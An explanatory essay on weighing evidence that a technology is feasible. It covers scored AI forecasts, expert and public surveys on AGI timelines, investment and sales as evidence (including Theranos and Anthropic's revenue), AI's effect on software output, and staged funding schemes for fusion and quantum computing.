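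### Forecasts with scores

Since 2021 researchers have run better tests, in which people give numbers for AI results a few years ahead and an organiser scores them. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

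In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict results on several AI tests. At the time, the best system could solve 6.9 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set taken from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3. On a test of 57 academic subjects they expected 57.1 per cent, but the result was 67.5. They were too optimistic about a third test, which measured how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering. They expected 70.4 per cent, but the best system reached 66.6.

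A larger tournament in 2022 compared experts with "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, giving the forecasts Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. The experts did better, but a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Participants in the same tournament also expected hydrogen made with renewable power to become cheap sooner than it did.

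The pattern continued in a survey that began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026, about a year later. The 60 per cent forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't account for how early the proof came in the 15-year forecast period.

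Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and knowledge. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the misses share a cause, the unexpected success of larger models and of training on problems a computer can check. Forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s, such as Simon and Newell, expected too much. Nobody has yet scored many forecasts about AI in ordinary work.

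### What two surveys asked about AGI

The AI research society AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and a fifth in companies. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Like Rutherford's "no", this answer is about only one route. A researcher could think that current methods will fail and still expect someone to find a better one within five years. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) treats the answer as good reason to doubt that AGI is close, which is a broader conclusion than it supports. The phrase "current approaches" is also out of date, because developers have greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning since the survey. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions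 on, and only about 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, for example, so the 76 per cent may not represent all 475.

Some of AAAI's questions could never be scored. For example, 62 per cent of respondents said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, but nobody has a way to count techniques.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked for dates and defined its milestone, AGI, much more carefully. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must do better than 90 per cent of professionals, judged by how people performed in 2025, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047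 among superforecasters.

Newspapers can easily misreport those years, because they are conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer in both groups was 80 per cent. It then asked for the date if that happened. The experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. Multiplying the medians gives a rough unconditional forecast:

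- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40 per cent
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent

The experts therefore don't give AGI even odds until the late 2050s. They also gave an average 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. They apparently think AI could transform society before it meets such a strict definition of AGI.

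### Wording, selection and interest

Small changes in a question can move the answer by decades. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and the year for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Forecasts also changed between surveys. A year earlier, the date for tasks had been 2060.

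Even careful organisers can misread their own question. The Forecasting Research Institute often asks what its panel will agree on, because a vote can settle that. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had reported answers to one such question as if they were the panel's own probabilities. It corrected the report after readers objected.

Forecasts depend as much on who answers as on what they are asked. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

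*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that the public sample was 10,980 people from an opt-in online panel, weighted to match the population, and the staff sample was 1,334 people, unweighted. Only the public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 per cent did, depending on the question. The analysis left these answers out, but they cannot explain the gap, because the public figure would still have been only about half if all of them had been yes. When the poll was repeated in September, the public figure rose from 39 to 44 per cent.

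The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Staff use the newest models every day, which may make them better judges. But they also gain if their employer succeeds, and they chose to work there. Salvaggio points out that few people train for a career pursuing something they believe is impossible, so a poll of those building AGI leaves out many doubters. The group of university researchers could be skewed too, since those who expect the most from current methods may leave for companies.

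The effects of knowledge, interest and selection on experts' forecasts are hard to separate because all three come with the same job. A survey by METR (2026) offers a partial check. Respondents thought that AI was doubling the value of their work in March 2026, and expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 a year later. METR's own staff, who also work closely with the newest models, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suggests that they remembered earlier research on how people overrate AI's help. In a trial METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

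### What forecasts add to measurement

If an expert simply continues a line on a chart, the funder could have done the same for nothing. In the 2026 survey, experts predicted the longest task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, using METR's time horizons. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, with 8.4 months to go. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach

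1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

The median expert said 3.4 hours. The newer rate of one doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours 6 minutes. Whether or not the experts extrapolated from the older trend, their judgement added nothing to it on this question. A funder who had followed the newer measurements would have expected a higher figure.

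Forecasts are more useful for questions that existing measurements can't answer, such as how long employers will take to reorganise around a capable AI, or how many years of repairs a first fusion plant will need. An expert can combine what is known about such questions, and the expert's reasons may be more useful than the date. For example, a fusion engineer who says "2045, because we have never bred tritium" tells a funder which experiment to pay for next.

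Changes of mind are also informative if the same people are asked twice. Otherwise, an average can move just because different people answered, as the blog post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out. The post follows named forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Among panel members who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's survey both times, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity rose from 38 to 53 per cent in nine months. These changes show that recent results surprised people who already followed the field, though two reversals in two years also show how unsettled their views are.

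For planning, the spread of a forecast matters more than its median. If experts' median date for AGI is 2050 but they give it a 20 per cent chance by 2039, an official who needs ten years to retrain a workforce cannot wait for the median date. It would still be unwise to cancel a power station because of that 20 per cent chance.

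## What money, use and staged funding reveal

Investment is not necessarily better evidence than a survey of experts, even though an investor who puts $100 million into a fusion company can lose all of it and most forecasters risk only their reputations. Investors can sensibly back companies that will probably fail. If success would return 30 times the stake, an investor breaks even on average when the chance of success is 1 in 30, or about 3 per cent. Some investors also plan to sell their shares before anyone knows whether the technology works, so the next buyer's beliefs matter more to them than whether it does.

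Sales are better evidence when customers pay for something that already exists. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a fusion plant that the company Helion planned to start in 2028. A customer who pays only on delivery risks little by signing, so the contract is weak evidence that the plant will run.

### How promises turn into evidence

Since the 1990s, sociologists such as Harro van Lente and Nik Brown have studied how promises about a technology affect people before anyone can check them, a field they call the sociology of expectations. In their view, a promise is more than a prediction because it helps whoever makes it get money, staff and political support. Van Lente described a cycle in which researchers make a promise, funders accept it, and the promise becomes a target the researchers have to meet.

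People can mistake investment in a technology for evidence that it will work. Suppose a start-up promises fusion power within ten years and raises $50 million. A newspaper reports the investment as a sign that fusion is close. Another investor reads the report and puts in $200 million, and a minister announces a fusion programme so that the country will not fall behind. The start-up quotes the minister in its next pitch. Fusion now looks much more credible, but nobody has made a new measurement of a plasma. If ten funds invest because the first one did, their decisions together provide little more evidence than the first fund's.

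Expecting a technology to advance can help it advance. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. Chip makers and their suppliers came to plan around his prediction, which helped them meet it. Belief in large neural networks similarly brought in the money to train them. But this works only if the result is physically possible, and the $5 million Utah committed to cold fusion research did not make palladium cells produce excess heat.

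The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, noticed that the people most certain about a technology are often those who depend on it without building it. The builders know its weak points, and its opponents already distrust it. Investors usually depend on a technology without building it, so they have good reason to talk to the engineers as well as the chief executive.

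### Theranos and the missing test

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and said its machines could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The company raised more than $700 million, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion.

Anyone could have checked the claim by taking blood from the same patients in two ways and comparing Theranos's results with an ordinary laboratory's. In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou recounts that a consultant to the pharmacy chain Walgreens proposed such a comparison with 50 patients. Holmes declined, but Walgreens went ahead with the deal and later put Theranos testing centres in its shops, partly because its executives feared that a rival chain would partner with Theranos instead. Holmes also showed investors a report to which she had added the logo of the drug company Pfizer, so some of them thought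 Pfizer had endorsed the technology.

In October 2015 Carreyrou reported in The Wall Street Journal that Theranos was running most of its tests on ordinary machines from other companies. The next year Theranos threw out two years of results from its own device, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Most of Theranos's money came from wealthy families and general funds, while investors who specialised in medical technology largely stayed away. Who had refused to invest, and why, was therefore a better guide than the total raised. The $700 million was weak evidence that the technology worked, because none of the investors had insisted on a 50-patient test. The company's collapse doesn't show that nobody can build such a blood-testing machine.

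### What Anthropic's sales show

Customers of an AI company can test the product every day, and many keep paying. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after growing by about 144 per cent in the second quarter.

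Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company still had a quarterly net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating loss, which excludes the charge, was $567 million, or about 3 per cent of revenue. Customers were therefore paying nearly enough to cover operating costs.

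Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Of that, $70 billion is due in the next 12 months, slightly more than one year of revenue at the same rate. These commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, so they show what Anthropic expects rather than what AI can do.

The revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, or at least expect to, but it doesn't show how much more they produce with it. Programmers are the best group to study because they took up AI early and leave detailed records.

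*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a batch of code changes submitted for review. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

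AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces, and the share of pull requests they later reversed did not rise. But each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent. He and colleagues say that none of these results shows what the extra code was worth.

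The company's spending grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. The tool may still have been a bargain, since $856 is small compared with a programmer's salary. But an investor can't use an AI company's revenue growth to measure how much its customers' output has grown.

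### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The effects below are for developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone:

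| What they counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. People still have to review the code, decide what to release and prepare it for users, and AI has speeded up these stages less. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if it can't replace it at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI's output and the human effort that follows it. If the two count equally, which is an assumption made here only to show the arithmetic, then

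output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is what AI supplies, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, and no further increase in A can raise it noticeably above that unless people also get more done.

Users were another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Releases of new apps had increased overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

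The revenue and the two studies are strong evidence that AI is useful now, but only weak evidence that it has already transformed even programming. They show much less about what it will do later. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around them. A small early effect could therefore come from either a transformative technology that people have not yet learned to use or an ordinary one. To tell them apart, an investor can watch the effect on software releases, shown in the bottom row of the table. Early tools that only completed lines of code raised releases by 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for all the tools together, so the effect is growing.

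### Why a strict test is worth paying for

A funder who can't tell from money or sales whether a goal is feasible can pay to find out. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of paying $10 billion. In millions of dollars, the average result of funding it outright is

0.05 × 10,000 − 1,000 = −500

so the funder should refuse. Now suppose that the first $50 million pays for a test of the hardest part, and the funder spends the other $950 million only if the project passes. Assume for now that a project which would succeed always passes.

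With a strict test, the project has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes it has a 50 per cent chance of success:

−50 + 0.10 × (0.50 × 10,000 − 950) = +355

With an easy test, it has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and then a 10 per cent chance of success:

−50 + 0.50 × (0.10 × 10,000 − 950) = −25

The overall chance of success is 5 per cent with either test, and both tests cost the same, but they differ in how well they screen out projects that would fail. Of 100 projects like this one, 95 would fail. The strict test lets 5 of those through and the easy test lets 45 through, and each failing project that gets through costs the funder another $950 million. With these figures, a test is worth buying only if fewer than about 47 per cent of projects pass.

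The strict test would still be worth using if it wrongly rejected half of the projects that would have succeeded, because the expected value would be about $129 million. The easy test is more dangerous than its small average loss suggests, because once a project has passed it, paying for the next stage looks sensible even though the funder should never have started. The remaining $950 million buys a 10 per cent chance of $10 billion, which is worth $1 billion on average.

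An idea can be worth pursuing at $50 million but not at $1 billion. The 1989 cold fusion panel reached roughly this conclusion when it favoured small experiments over a research centre. Staged funding helps less when no cheap test exists. The physicists behind ITER, for example, could not find out how a very large plasma behaves without building a very large machine.

### The fusion milestone programme

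The US Department of Energy pays fusion companies in stages. Its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program follows a method that NASA used from 2006 to get private spacecraft built. NASA dropped one company, Rocketplane Kistler, after it failed to raise enough private money. By then NASA had paid it $32 million of a possible $207 million. SpaceX met its milestones, and its capsule reached the International Space Station in 2012.

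The department chose eight fusion companies in May 2023. Agreeing terms took a year of difficult negotiation, and the companies were to share $46 million at first (Behr, 2024, *White House forges deals with fusion pioneers*). American Nuclear Society's *Fusion fired up?* explains that each company negotiates its milestones with the department and gets federal money only after the department verifies that it has completed one. By early 2025 the eight had together raised more than $350 million, over seven times the initial federal sum. The programme may have attracted some investors, but others would probably have invested anyway.

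The milestones differ greatly in how much they test. Commonwealth Fusion Systems says in *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy* that it received $8 million after the Department of Energy validated a production version of a magnet for SPARC. The company had run that magnet for a month under the conditions it would face in the machine, a test that a badly designed magnet would have failed.

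In June 2026 the US Department of Energy approved an early power-plant design and a technology plan from Xcimer, a laser-fusion company. World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026) reports that Xcimer finalised an agreement in October for up to $30.5 million more, which the department will pay as the company meets further milestones. A design is necessary, but a team could write a good one for a plant that would never work, so approval is a relatively easy test to pass. Xcimer's next phases include full-scale tests of parts of the system, which should show more.

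To judge how strict the programme is, an outsider would need a list of the milestones that companies had missed, which award announcements don't provide.

### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, runs a larger scheme for quantum computers. It wants to know whether anyone can build a useful one by 2033, and counts a machine as useful if the value of its computing exceeds its cost. Companies go through three stages:

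| Stage | What the company does | Approximate length | Most DARPA will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a plausible machine | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | Sets out its research plan, the risks and the prototypes it needs | 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Works with a government team that tests parts and prototypes | 36 months | $300 million |

DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) sets the same tasks and payments for every company in Stage A: up to $150,000 for the opening meeting, $500,000 for a design review in the fourth month and $350,000 for the final report. In Stage C, DARPA will pay a company each year no more than half of what the company spends that year on developing its machine, so the company must also risk its own or its investors' money.

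According to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers* (2024), a company that gets through Stage C will have convinced the agency that it is ready to finish the design and start manufacturing, but it still will not have built a useful quantum computer.

In the latest results, from October 2026, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). These four came from the 11 companies that DARPA's *Stage B Selection* covered in November 2025, and the other seven were still in Stage B. DARPA has therefore not yet publicly eliminated anyone at Stage B, so it is too early to say how strict that stage is. DARPA has evaluated more than 20 organisations, but a company's absence from its current list doesn't mean it failed, because the list also leaves out companies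 that have finished one stage and are waiting for their next contract.

DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. Suppose that each of the six in Stage C has a 15 per cent chance. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62 per cent

If they all depend on the same unsolved problem, it could be as low as 15 per cent. The companies use different hardware, from trapped atoms to silicon chips, but they share the risk that quantum computers will have too few valuable uses. DARPA acknowledged in its 2026 announcement that, for most proposed uses, nobody has finished a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary computers.

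### When a company chooses its own milestones

A company usually knows better than its funder which tests it will pass. If it can choose the tests, it has a reason to choose easy ones or to leave the hardest until most of the money is spent. Astro Teller, who runs Alphabet's research company X, compares this to a plan to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. Building the pedestal first would look like progress, even though teaching the monkey is the hard part.

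The Department of Energy negotiates milestones with each company, so how strict the milestones are depends on how well its officials understand the technology. DARPA sets common tasks but expects each company to propose how to calculate its own machine's dollar value. DARPA also has to discourage exaggeration. One prospective applicant asked whether a company that expected to deliver in 2036 should claim 2033 instead. DARPA advised such a company to say what it would build by 2036 and what it would have achieved by 2033.

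Pacific Fusion has published five milestones by which it wants investors to judge every fusion company: proof of concept, scientific gain, net facility gain, power gain and affordable power. The company estimates that a facility must produce three to four times as much fusion energy as it initially stores to reach power gain, or net electricity. An investor could use the list to compare companies that quote different kinds of "gain".

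Pacific Fusion marks the first milestone as already achieved, citing the triple product that Sandia National Laboratories reached with MagLIF before Pacific Fusion existed. The result is relevant because the company's design resembles Sandia's machine, but it came from fuel at only 2.6 keV and isn't evidence of whether the company can build its own machine. The company's next test, building one module that delivers more than a trillion watts at its peak, is more informative. It would then need about 155 more modules.

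The company's letter also gives a threshold for scientific gain that looks wrong. It puts the requirement for most approaches at a triple product above about 10¹⁹ keV·s/m³ and a temperature above 1 keV. The Alcator C tokamak exceeded both figures in 1984 but was far from breakeven. This is probably a slip, since a company gains little from an error that any plasma physicist would notice. But an investor who trusted the figures would accept machines that fall far short of scientific gain. A funder can avoid this by having an outside physicist set the thresholds and asking for the riskiest test first.

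### Preparing before the answer is known

An investor can wait for the next test, but a government may have to act before anyone knows whether a technology is feasible. The clearest case is encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break some of the codes that protect government records, and a spy could copy the encrypted records now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a rule. A government is already late if

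x + y > z

where x is how many years the records must stay secret, y is how many years it needs to switch to safer codes, and z is how many years remain before someone builds the computer. With records that must stay secret for 10 years and a switch that takes 8, a government is late even if the computer is 15 years away. The US standards agency began looking for safer codes in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, without waiting to learn whether anyone could build the machine.

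Rules for fusion power stations are less urgent because nobody is harmed if they come a few years early or late. Some preparation takes little effort, though. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials instead of those for fission reactors, so companies could design around that decision.

Money is a better sign of a government's commitment than a plan. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) presents a strategy for reaching commercial fusion faster than ever before. But *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the administration's 2027 budget would cut fusion by roughly $40 million. That is about 5 per cent of the $790 million that the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*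 gives for the department's main fusion programme in 2025. A grid planner could reasonably reserve a site for a fusion plant now, at little cost, without counting on its electricity.

The human bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found slow the effect of better AI models on the economy, so officials get some warning. But companies can remove such bottlenecks quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing more of the code than people were within months of the order to double output. A labour ministry that waits for national productivity figures could therefore start retraining workers too late. It could design a programme and train a small staff now, and decide in advance how much hiring or output must change before it spends the rest.
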